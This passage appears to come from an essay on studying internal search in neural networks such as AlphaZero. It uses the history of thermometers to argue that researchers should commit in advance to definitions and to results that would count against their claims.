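The history of temperature supports this. People made useful thermometers for well over a century before physicists could define temperature without reference to a particular substance. Mercury and alcohol thermometers that agreed at the freezing and boiling points could disagree in between, and people could investigate the disagreement because each instrument gave a definite reading. If they had adjusted the scales after each measurement to get the number they expected, they would have learned nothing from it.

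Researchers can likewise study search without a final definition, but before each experiment they should write down what they mean by search and which result would count against it. Jenner and colleagues used a loose notion of look-ahead, but they drew a prediction from it that could have failed. Vendrov and the commenter had no such test for AlphaZero's network, so one could be certain that it searched while the other doubted it, without either risking being proved wrong.

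People who use the results in arguments about risk should also say in advance which results would change their minds. Those who fear internal goals could say which result would make them less worried, and those who hope to replace such goals could say which would make them give up on the proposal. If someone would reach the same conclusion whether or not the network searches, the experiment isn't evidence for that conclusion.
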